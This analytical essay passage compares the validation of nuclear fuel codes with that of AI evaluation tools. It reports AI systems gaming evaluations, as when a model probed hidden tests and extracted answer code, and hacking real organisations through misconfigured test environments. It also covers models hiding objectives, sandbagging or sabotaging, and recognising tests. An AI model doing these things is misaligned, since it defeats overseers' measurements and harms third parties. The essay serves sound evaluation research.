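There were more measurements of the gas that fission produces, some of which escapes from the pellet into the rod. Sam Armijo, a member of the ACRS, suggested that codes fitted to these measurements must already contain the conductivity effect somewhere. The NRC's transcript records why fitting them was not enough. Gas escapes faster from hotter fuel, so a code that makes the fuel too cool will also predict too little escaping gas. The developer then raises the rate at which gas moves through the pellet until the prediction matches the measurements. That rate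 is very hard to measure directly, and the data don't rule out the adjustment. The gas prediction is now right, but the temperature is still wrong, and so is everything else that depends on it, including the heat stored in the fuel and the strain on the cladding.

Reviewers look for this sort of compensating error in accident simulators. FRAPCON had relied on it too, so after its developers corrected the conductivity, they had to readjust four or five parameters in the gas model.

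The NRC made the problem worse by letting plants use fuel up to a burnup of 62 gigawatt-days per tonne. Clifford told the ACRS members that one could argue it should not have done so if it had data only up to 40. He said the root cause was the continued use of old codes well beyond their range of applicability. The owners had not broken a written limit, since the NRC had allowed the higher burnup. Clifford quoted a rule of thumb that the effect is about 58°F for every 10 gigawatt-days per tonne, so the gap of 22 between the end of the data and the limit would account for nearly 130°F.

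Lack of data explains the original approvals, but it doesn't explain the twelve years between the correction of FRAPCON and the 2009 notice. The NRC was already concerned about high-burnup fuel. In 1994 it warned that this fuel might fail more easily than people had thought. By the mid-1990s, according to the NRC, reactors were reaching burnups twice as high as its staff had expected when they wrote the rules on loss-of-coolant accidents. In 1998 the NRC adopted a research plan on the subject. These concerns were mainly about how fuel behaves in an accident, but they were also a good reason to check the codes.

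Clifford's explanation was that an approval is hard to revoke. Plants' operating documents cite the approved codes, owners use the codes every time they refuel, and the NRC's own rules make it hard to impose new requirements on existing plants. The staff had a code that could reveal the error, but no routine required them to compare it with methods they had already approved.

### Did the safety margins absorb the error?

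IEEE Spectrum's *NRC Asks Owners of 11 Westinghouse Fueled Nuclear Plants* cites a newspaper report in which a Westinghouse spokesperson said the public need not be concerned. There is a reasonable argument for this view. Vendors checked their calculations one by one and found that some were still conservative without any correction. If a plant's calculated peak was 1,800°F, adding 200 degrees would still leave it 200 degrees below the limit. The error also tends to be largest in the oldest fuel rods, which usually generate the least heat. Jackson said that an effect of 20 degrees would not justify forcing an owner to act before 2016 or 2017, though he might take more dramatic action for an effect of 200 degrees.

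The margins seem to have prevented an emergency. They are a weaker argument for having left the codes unchanged, because nobody could know that a plant's margin was large enough until someone had calculated the size of the error. The 2011 notice was also about realistic methods, which use less pessimistic assumptions and so leave less room for such an error. A plant at 2,050°F has room for an error of 150 degrees, but not 200 or 300.

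The limits were also in doubt, because research had shown that cladding becomes brittle more easily at high burnup. The NRC was considering a new rule under which the permitted oxidation would fall as fuel aged, from about 17 per cent for new fuel to 6 per cent for the oldest. It had judged that operating plants had enough margin to wait for that change, partly because their analyses contained conservative assumptions. That may well have been right, but an owner who uses the same conservative assumption to offset both brittle cladding and hotter fuel counts the same margin twice.

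### Approval with a condition attached

The case persuaded NRC staff that vendors should have to keep checking an approved code against new evidence. As a condition of approving PRIME, GE's replacement fuel code, the staff required the vendor to send a letter every five years listing any new data and showing that the data don't change the code's predictions or stated uncertainties. If Halden had published a new test, for example, the vendor would have had to simulate it with PRIME and compare the results. Clifford intended to put a similar condition on all future fuel codes.

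The ACRS members disagreed about this condition. Armijo feared "perpetual requalification" with no benefit to safety, since researchers always produce more data, most of which changes nothing. Graham Wallis, the committee's consultant, thought the condition might discourage research if every discovery created more paperwork. William Shack liked it because it placed responsibility on the companies that use the codes.

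The alternative was for approvals to expire. An international review of the NRC had recommended approving codes only for fixed periods, and Russia already reassessed the evidence for its certificates every ten years. Armijo could accept this if the period was much longer than five years. Wallis saw an advantage in twenty years, because a new generation of regulators would then have to find out what was in the code and why.

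A letter every five years would probably have exposed the conductivity problem in the 1990s, when the Halden results appeared. The NRC's own contractor knew about the effect by 1997, so the letter would have been useful mainly as a formal reason for the staff to reopen the approval.

Michael Corradini, another member, objected that this solved only part of the problem. A vendor might take years to develop a better code and the NRC years to review it, and owners might then wait for someone else to use it first. GE's customers can switch fairly easily because their operating documents refer to a single general GE document. Once the NRC approves an updated version of that document, they can use the new method without asking to change their licences. Clifford wanted Westinghouse to submit a plan for retiring its old code, PAD4, along with the replacement, PAD5, so that the NRC could approve both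 together.

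## AI evaluation tools and the errors found in them

An AI evaluation tool gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores its behaviour. Unlike the user of an accident simulator, the evaluator can observe real behaviour, but the score also depends on decisions made by the tool's builders. In 2026, developers and testing organisations publicly reported errors in several widely used tools.

### The parts of the tool

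SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, tests the programming ability of AI systems. Its tasks come from faults that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that programmers later repaired. The AI system gets the fault report and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own repair. A grading program then runs two sets of tests that the system can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The other checks that the repair hasn't broken anything else. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

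A language model on its own only produces text. To edit files and run programs, it needs a harness, the software that presents the task and supplies tools, memory and a budget. The choice of harness can change a score tenfold. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the company's GPT-4 model solved 2.7 per cent of a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3 per cent with a better one.

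The score also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out the system's best performance. They can reword the instructions, add tools or raise the budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British government test of hacking ability in which a tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on what the system could do.

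Elicitation can also inflate a score if evaluators adjust the setup on the same tasks they report, much as an accident simulator can look more accurate than it is when tested on the data used to tune it. The UK's AI Security Institute keeps separate tasks for adjusting the setup and for reporting scores, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

Tests like those in SWE-bench can't grade an essay or a laboratory plan, so evaluators often have another language model grade these against a list of criteria. AISI calibrates these graders using scores from human experts. In its *Best Practice* guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, also recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

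The last part is the statistical method that converts passes and failures into the published figure. As with a nuclear evaluation model, changing any part produces a different tool.

### From a transcript to a capability threshold

Developers use evaluations partly to decide whether a system has become dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical must have safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends which safeguards are necessary.

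In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, considered whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's main measure is the time horizon. A system with a time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the system takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the evaluation procedure. Staff first choose a harness and fix technical problems using a small set of practice tasks. They then run the AI system six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Each run produces a pass or fail mark and a transcript of what the system wrote and did. Language models and keyword searches flag transcripts in which the system may have cheated, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether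 to change the marks.

METR then fits a curve to the marks. In the formula that METR (2026) gives in a post on its modelling assumptions, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Cheating cast doubt on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. METR (2026) detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model used its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

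METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

A simplified calculation shows how much the marks matter. If β is 0.6 and a system passes 55 per cent of tasks that take a human 8 hours, the formula gives a time horizon of about 11 hours. If reviewers re-mark the runs and the pass rate rises to 80 per cent, the time horizon becomes about 81 hours, because the curve is so shallow that the predicted pass rate doesn't fall to 50 per cent until tasks are ten times as long. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so most of that increase would be extrapolation. It already warns that measurements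 above 16 hours are unreliable.

The fault began in the tasks and their environment, which let the system reach hidden tests and answers, and the grader then accepted the results. METR's reviewers caught the problem before publication. They had also caught it with an earlier model, GPT-5.4, whose time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human review. But no scoring rule can determine how GPT-5.6 Sol would have performed if it hadn't cheated.

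METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold, because other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities both suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing systems. METR had also agreed to let OpenAI review and approve the post, although it says the review did not change its conclusions.

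The conclusion may well be right, but the time horizon did little to support it. A nuclear reviewer can compare a calculated temperature with a fixed limit, whereas METR had to judge from a mixture of evidence whether the model could fully automate AI research. AISI has described a stricter aim of defining in advance which evaluation results would put a system above a threshold.

### Errors and choices in the statistics

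On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program was supposed to find the values of h and β that best fitted the marks, but it also applied a penalty that grew with the square of β. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong system, a shallower curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length, so the time horizon came out too long. Removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent.

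Verification could have caught this error, because a reviewer could have found it by reading the code, without testing any AI system. METR published the analysis code, so outsiders at least had the chance to find it.

Some reasonable choices affect the result more than the mistake did. With the corrected method, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but this falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if only METR's private tasks are used. Almost all of the gap comes from a few public AI research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the gap mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

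In one check, METR changed each of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a pass. Although this improved the results, the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on very easy tasks had led the program to fit a shallow curve. Without them, the curve was steeper and fell to a 50 per cent success rate at a shorter task length.

The human times are uncertain too. Of the 228 tasks in the current set, 31 take a human at least 8 hours, and METR (2026) had measured the human time for only five of those and estimated the rest. By its analysis, about 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Correcting for this noise might lower Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR is very unsure of the size of this effect.

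Most of these changes stay within METR's published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction, so a reader who took the intervals seriously would not have been badly misled. But one of the method's main authors warned in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Programming tasks that reject correct answers

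OpenAI had known since 2024 that many SWE-bench tasks were faulty. It had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of them, with three people checking each task. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3 per cent of the sample. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators then published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

That screening still missed a lot. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, each reviewed by at least six engineers. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

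- In 35.5 per cent, the tests insisted on details the task didn't specify. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", so it rejected any repair that used another name.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.
- The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, so the figure of 59.4 per cent applies to those tasks and not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, compared with the 80.9 per cent that the best AI system had reached.

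Some systems could pass even the faulty tests because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's recorded reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's history. OpenAI also found that models from Anthropic and Google, and one of its own, could all reproduce details of some tasks or solutions.

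Faulty tests make a system look less capable than it is, while memorised answers make it look more capable, so the two errors can offset each other. A plausible score therefore doesn't show that the tests are sound or that the system hasn't memorised answers, just as an accident simulator can produce a plausible result from compensating errors.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249.

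The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks were impossible, no system could score more than 70 per cent, so AI systems must have passed some of the broken ones. One likely reason is that some tests check too little, so they accept incomplete repairs. This was the fault that human reviewers chose most often for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents. The true number of broken tasks may be higher than either count, because the detailed reviews did not cover the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

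### Wrong answers in a mathematics test

FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, keeps nearly all of them private. This reduces the risk that AI systems have memorised the answers, but it also means that fewer outsiders can spot mistakes.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in an update on 12 June, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Together these were 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 per cent. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the main set of 300 problems was completed in February 2025 and the 50 hardest in June 2025.

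Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Every system's score went up after the update, which suggests that the old version had marked many correct answers wrong. The ranking of the systems hardly changed.

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment similarly say that rankings can stay correct even when errors make the totals wrong. A customer choosing between two AI systems could have used the old scores safely enough. But the scores understated ability, which is dangerous when checking for a safety threshold because a system could pass it unnoticed.

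### One system with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can learn unfamiliar games without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model in September 2026, each from a different harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of about $26,000, with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9 per cent, at a cost of about $19,000, with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

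The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

OpenAI noticed the problem before GPT-6 Astra came out, when it was puzzled by how badly its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the shortfall to the official harness, which did not retain reasoning or condense conversations.

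Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are correct. The standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, and the adapter better shows what a capable user could get out of this model. Many reports, including one by TNW, mistakenly compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent in the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

A developer has a commercial interest in using the harness that gives the higher score. But in a safety evaluation, the higher score is usually the more cautious one to use. If an evaluator tests a dangerous ability with only the standard harness, they could conclude that a system falls below a threshold that users would easily get it past with a different harness.

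### Test environments open to the outside

Evaluators test an AI system's hacking ability by having it try to break into computers, so they must make sure that it can reach only the computers in the test. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models at three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April.

Both the test environment and the checks on it were at fault in these cases. An engineer can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before a run, and software can stop the system at the first unexpected connection during it. More than three months passed between the earliest evaluations and the disclosure, which suggests that such checks were missing or didn't work, although Anthropic may have discovered the break-ins well before it announced them.

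Published advice on evaluations has focused on errors in the score. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook lists five hazards: cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks, and deliberate underperformance by a system that recognises the test. It doesn't list escape from the test environment. Escape belongs there because it affects the score as well as safety, since an attack on a real company is not the task the evaluators meant to measure.

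### Who found the errors, and what relied on them

| Tool | Part at fault | Who reported it | Time in use before the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tasks, grader and leaked answers | OpenAI | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | Tasks and grader | OpenAI | At least 8 months |
| FrontierMath | Tasks and their reference answers | Epoch AI | More than 15 months for the main set |
| METR's time horizon | Statistical method | METR | Up to a year |
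| Hacking evaluations | Test environment | Anthropic | More than 3 months |

In each case, the organisation that reported the error had built the tool or used it to test its own models. METR doesn't say who first noticed its mistake.

OpenAI's audits were not independent by the standard of IEEE 1012. The company chose which tasks to examine and organised the reviewers, and it had a reason to blame the tasks its models failed because their scores were at stake. The first audit started from tasks that o3 had failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject good work and unlikely to find tests that accept bad work.

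There are still reasons to trust the main findings. OpenAI published examples that any programmer can check, and it had to retract its own advice because of the second audit. Epoch AI had less of a stake in the scores, but OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

At least one of the faulty tools was used in safety decisions. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations to judge whether a model had reached the Medium risk level for autonomy. OpenAI later updated the framework that defined these risk levels, making long-range autonomy a research topic instead of a formally tracked category. When it published the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI said that benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed results can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

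OpenAI has not identified a release that it would have handled differently with correct scores. There may be none, since it also used other evidence. But the audits re-examined the benchmarks, not the decisions that used them. American reactor owners have a duty to estimate the effect of a code error. The equivalent here would be to check whether corrected scores would have changed any past threshold decisions.

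## Whether an AI evaluation tool can be validated

No regulator required OpenAI, Epoch AI or METR to look for the errors they reported in their evaluation tools. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, want to see the evidence for a code before they rely on its results. The argument for treating AI evaluation tools the same way has seven premises:

1. The tool's owner can specify it completely and freeze a version of it.
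2. Reviewers can verify that the tool does what its specification says.
3. There is a reference to validate its results against.
4. A tool that is valid for today's AI systems stays valid for the next one.
5. Competent reviewers who are independent of the developer can get access.
6. Some decision depends on whether the tool is accepted.
7. The review can finish while the tool is still useful.

The first four are technical. The other three depend on which organisations exist and what powers they have.

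### Freezing the tool

Much of an evaluation tool is ordinary software and text, so its owner can save a numbered version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the full set of procedures, including which questions to ask, how to word the prompts and how to score the output. OpenAI also wants reports to state the model's reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and budget. Some evaluators already work this way. When METR enlarged its task set and moved to new evaluation software, it announced the change and retested models.

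However, a frozen tool can underestimate a new system, because prompts that work well for one model may work badly for another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems can tell a test from real use by showing each system a transcript and asking it questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. That fixed set lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

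The solution is to freeze the rule for adapting the tool instead of the exact settings. Li and colleagues assembled 20 questions, including four from the earlier set, set aside a fifth of the transcripts for calibration, and tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions on them. The rule keeps the combination that scores best. In trials on four models, the chosen questions generally did at least as well as the fixed set on transcripts outside the calibration sample. A reviewer can examine such a rule before anyone applies it to a new model.

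The evaluator also has to identify exactly which version of a model is being tested, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. They found that in long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

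Even an unchanged model can give different results under different settings. Kaplan retrained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, a version trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice. But the behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was switched off. A safety result obtained with reasoning on therefore doesn't apply if a customer switches it off to save money.

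None of this makes freezing impossible, but the specification has to include the model's version and settings as well as the tool's.

### Verifying a tool that contains a language model

Reviewers can check the ordinary program code in an evaluation tool as they would any other code, and could have caught METR's curve-fitting mistake that way. Kaplan describes a further check that doesn't require reading the code. In a null test, the evaluator compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The tool should report no difference, so any difference it reports is noise. The evaluator then measures models with known amounts of harmful training to find the smallest change the tool can detect. Kaplan's own tool passed the null test and reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

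Reviewers should also verify the statistics. Two of Kaplan's question sets contain 30 questions in six wordings each, so a model gives 180 answers. Kaplan treats these as 30 independent results, because a model that fails one wording will often fail the others. If the six answers to each question always agreed, counting all 180 as independent would make the error bars about 2.4 times too narrow.

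Verification is harder when a language model does the grading. No specification covers how it should judge every possible answer, so reading the code can't confirm that it judges correctly. Evaluators have to measure how well it judges by comparing its marks with those of human experts.

Kaplan argues that a grader's errors matter less when the aim is to detect a change, because the same biases affect both measurements. Suppose a grader misses 30 per cent of harmful answers, and a model's true rate of harmful answers rises from 10 to 20 per cent. The measured rate rises from 7 to 14 per cent, so the evaluator can still see that the model has got worse. But if the safety limit is 15 per cent, the model passes when it should fail. An evaluator who compares a score with a fixed limit therefore needs to know how often the grader is wrong.

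### What the results should match

Engineers validate an accident simulator by comparing the temperatures it predicts with measured ones. Before anyone can validate an AI evaluation, they have to say what its score is supposed to measure. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it claims to measure. The International Network asks evaluators to define the concept precisely before testing, state what it leaves out, and explain why the chosen tasks represent it. It also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to favour qualities that a machine can easily score over the ones they care about.

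A score can lack construct validity even when the grader marks every answer correctly. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven aspects of a model's behaviour. Two, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, shifted clearly, but the overall score did not change. Anyone using that score to measure the model's safety would have missed the shifts.

Researchers can also test construct validity by experiment. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that wrote tests for behaviours researchers had specified. In 88 per cent of runs, its tests distinguished models trained to have the behaviour from models without it. A few subtle or rare behaviours accounted for most of the failures.

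One possible way to check a tool's results is to compare them with human performance. If experts can solve a programming task, the task isn't impossible, and the time they take helps show what a score means outside the test. This works best for capabilities, because no human score corresponds to a model's alignment. UK AISI points out that alignment is much harder to test, because the evaluator has to find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance.

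Events after release are closer to what the evaluator wants to predict. A developer could compare its released models' test results with the harm they later caused. But serious incidents may be too rare to estimate a rate, as reactor accidents are, and the evidence arrives after the decision to release. If a company withholds a model because of an alarming test result, nobody learns whether the model would have caused harm.

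Researchers can avoid the wait by training a model to have a hidden property and then checking whether the tool finds it. They know the right answer because they planted the property.

### Models with planted properties

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The model learned to exploit known flaws in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Teams that didn't know the objective then tried to find it by testing the model's behaviour, inspecting its internal workings and analysing its training data. Three of the four teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the experiment's design.

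All four teams examined the same model, so the experiment can't show how often their methods would work on other models. Human auditors also can't repeat such a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's researchers therefore gave the same problem to AI agents, which can start over as many times as needed. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent.

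Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 reference models for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and made four models with each. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, the researchers used a different method to train each model not to confess.

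An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the model's planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. Since every model had a planted behaviour, these figures don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

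Two smaller studies did include clean models, and their results were very different. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two models to hide some of their ability during tests and three harmless models with distracting quirks. A second team tried to tell them apart. At first it classified only one of the five correctly, judging all three harmless models to be hiding ability. With more access to the models, it classified two correctly.

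*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A human auditor working with an AI agent correctly distinguished three models trained to sabotage the company's work from two benign ones. The task was easier than in Taylor's study because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, whereas Taylor's first team was trying to win.

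The AI agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but those findings were lost when it summarised thousands of conversations. The agent therefore passed the test only with the help of an experienced reader, and the result doesn't support using the agent alone.

Planted properties may not resemble those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be easier to audit, because narrow training leaves clear traces. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder to detect than models that become deceptive by accident. If the direction of the error is unknown, an evaluator can't simply add a safety margin to allow for it.

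In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) partly answer this objection by testing behaviours that nobody planted. They briefly retrain a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it more readily than one that does not.

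Kane and colleagues tested their method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. In a large search, other researchers had found prompts that make the model claim to have run code when it hasn't, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let 5 per cent of the parameters change, the false claims about code reached 64 per cent of their level after full retraining, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. This is encouraging, but Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

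The reference models need checking too. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench, and only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. A tool that flagged those seven and cleared the other six would appear to have a detection rate of 54 per cent, although it may have made no mistakes.

### What 59 detections out of 59 would show

If a tool detects a planted property in all 59 reference models that an evaluator has collected, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the tool's true detection rate is at least about 95 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for 59 runs of an accident simulator. A tool with a true detection rate of 95 per cent would detect the property in all 59 models only about 4.8 per cent of the time.

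If the tool misses one of the 59, the lower bound falls to about 92 per cent. Testing fewer models gives a much lower bound, even if the tool catches them all. Anthropic's audit caught three saboteurs out of three, which supports a lower bound of only about 37 per cent. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can give no statistical guarantee from their ten models, five of which came from a trial round.

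The evaluator also needs to test the tool on clean models, because a tool that flagged every model would score 59 out of 59 on detection. If the tool raised no false alarms on 59 clean models, the evaluator could be equally confident that it flags at most about 5 per cent of clean models.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports both a false-positive rate and detection rates for a method of detecting deliberate underperformance. The threshold is set so that the method flags 10 per cent of 171 genuine models. At that setting, it caught 10 of 11 runs in which the underperformance was targeted but only 2 of 11 in which it was uniform, a difference that a single detection rate would have hidden.

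The 95 per cent bound is also valid only if the reference models are independent random draws from the population the evaluator cares about. AuditBench's 56 models don't meet this condition, because they cover only 14 behaviours and are all built on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. If success depended only on the behaviour, a perfect score on all 56 would provide no more evidence than 14 out of 14, and the lower bound would be about 81 per cent.

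Nobody can randomly sample the hidden properties that AI systems might develop, because no complete list of them exists. The bound therefore applies only to models produced in the same way as the 59.

### From the reference models to the next one

AuditBench shows that a tool that works well on one group of models can give little or no help on another, even when the groups have the same underlying model and behaviours and differ only in training. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs with the best tool. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. An evaluator who had validated the best tool only on the first group would not have known that it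 gave so little help on the second.

A new AI system may also differ from the reference models in other ways. It may use tools in new ways, and if it is more capable, it may be better at concealment or may solve test tasks in ways their designers didn't foresee. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat during training. After more safety training in a chat format, the model looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. Guidance on evaluating agents is also less developed. The International Network's first guide leaves them out, and according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next work will pay particular attention to them.

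Nuclear engineers also have to extrapolate, from small test rigs to a full-size reactor, so they test at several scales and check whether the error grows. AI evaluators could do the same with reference models of several sizes and generations. If a tool detected 95, 94 and 95 per cent of planted properties in three successive generations, they would have some reason to trust it on the fourth, but not if it detected 95, 85 and 70 per cent.

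Unlike reactor engineers, evaluators can also plant properties in copies of the new system and revalidate the tool on those copies before using it on the original. Anthropic's saboteurs were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the company tested its audit on models very close to one it had released. Using copies removes most differences in size and ability, but the properties are still planted, and evaluators have to repeat the work for each new system.

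### Systems that recognise a test

A reactor's cooling water behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. As it gets better at recognising tests, its test results may become a poorer guide to its behaviour in real use.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 AI systems could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The score is the chance that a system rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The systems scored between 0.76 and 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but they still made many mistakes. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

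Every system, whichever company had made it, rated conversations written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use. The identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Regenerating the last few replies with another model didn't remove the effect, so Li and colleagues adjusted the ratings statistically. The adjustment gives a fairer measure of awareness, but it doesn't make a safety test valid for a system that recognises the test.

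A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal workings of six open models and found that all of them distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI cites an evaluation in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by letting it know that high scores might block its release. In 52 per cent of these samples, reviewers found clear signs that the model suspected a test. They found no such signs when the model wasn't given that reason. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly.

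In another case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues caution in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that a model may have noticed subtler signs of a test without mentioning them, so its silence doesn't show that it was unaware of being tested.

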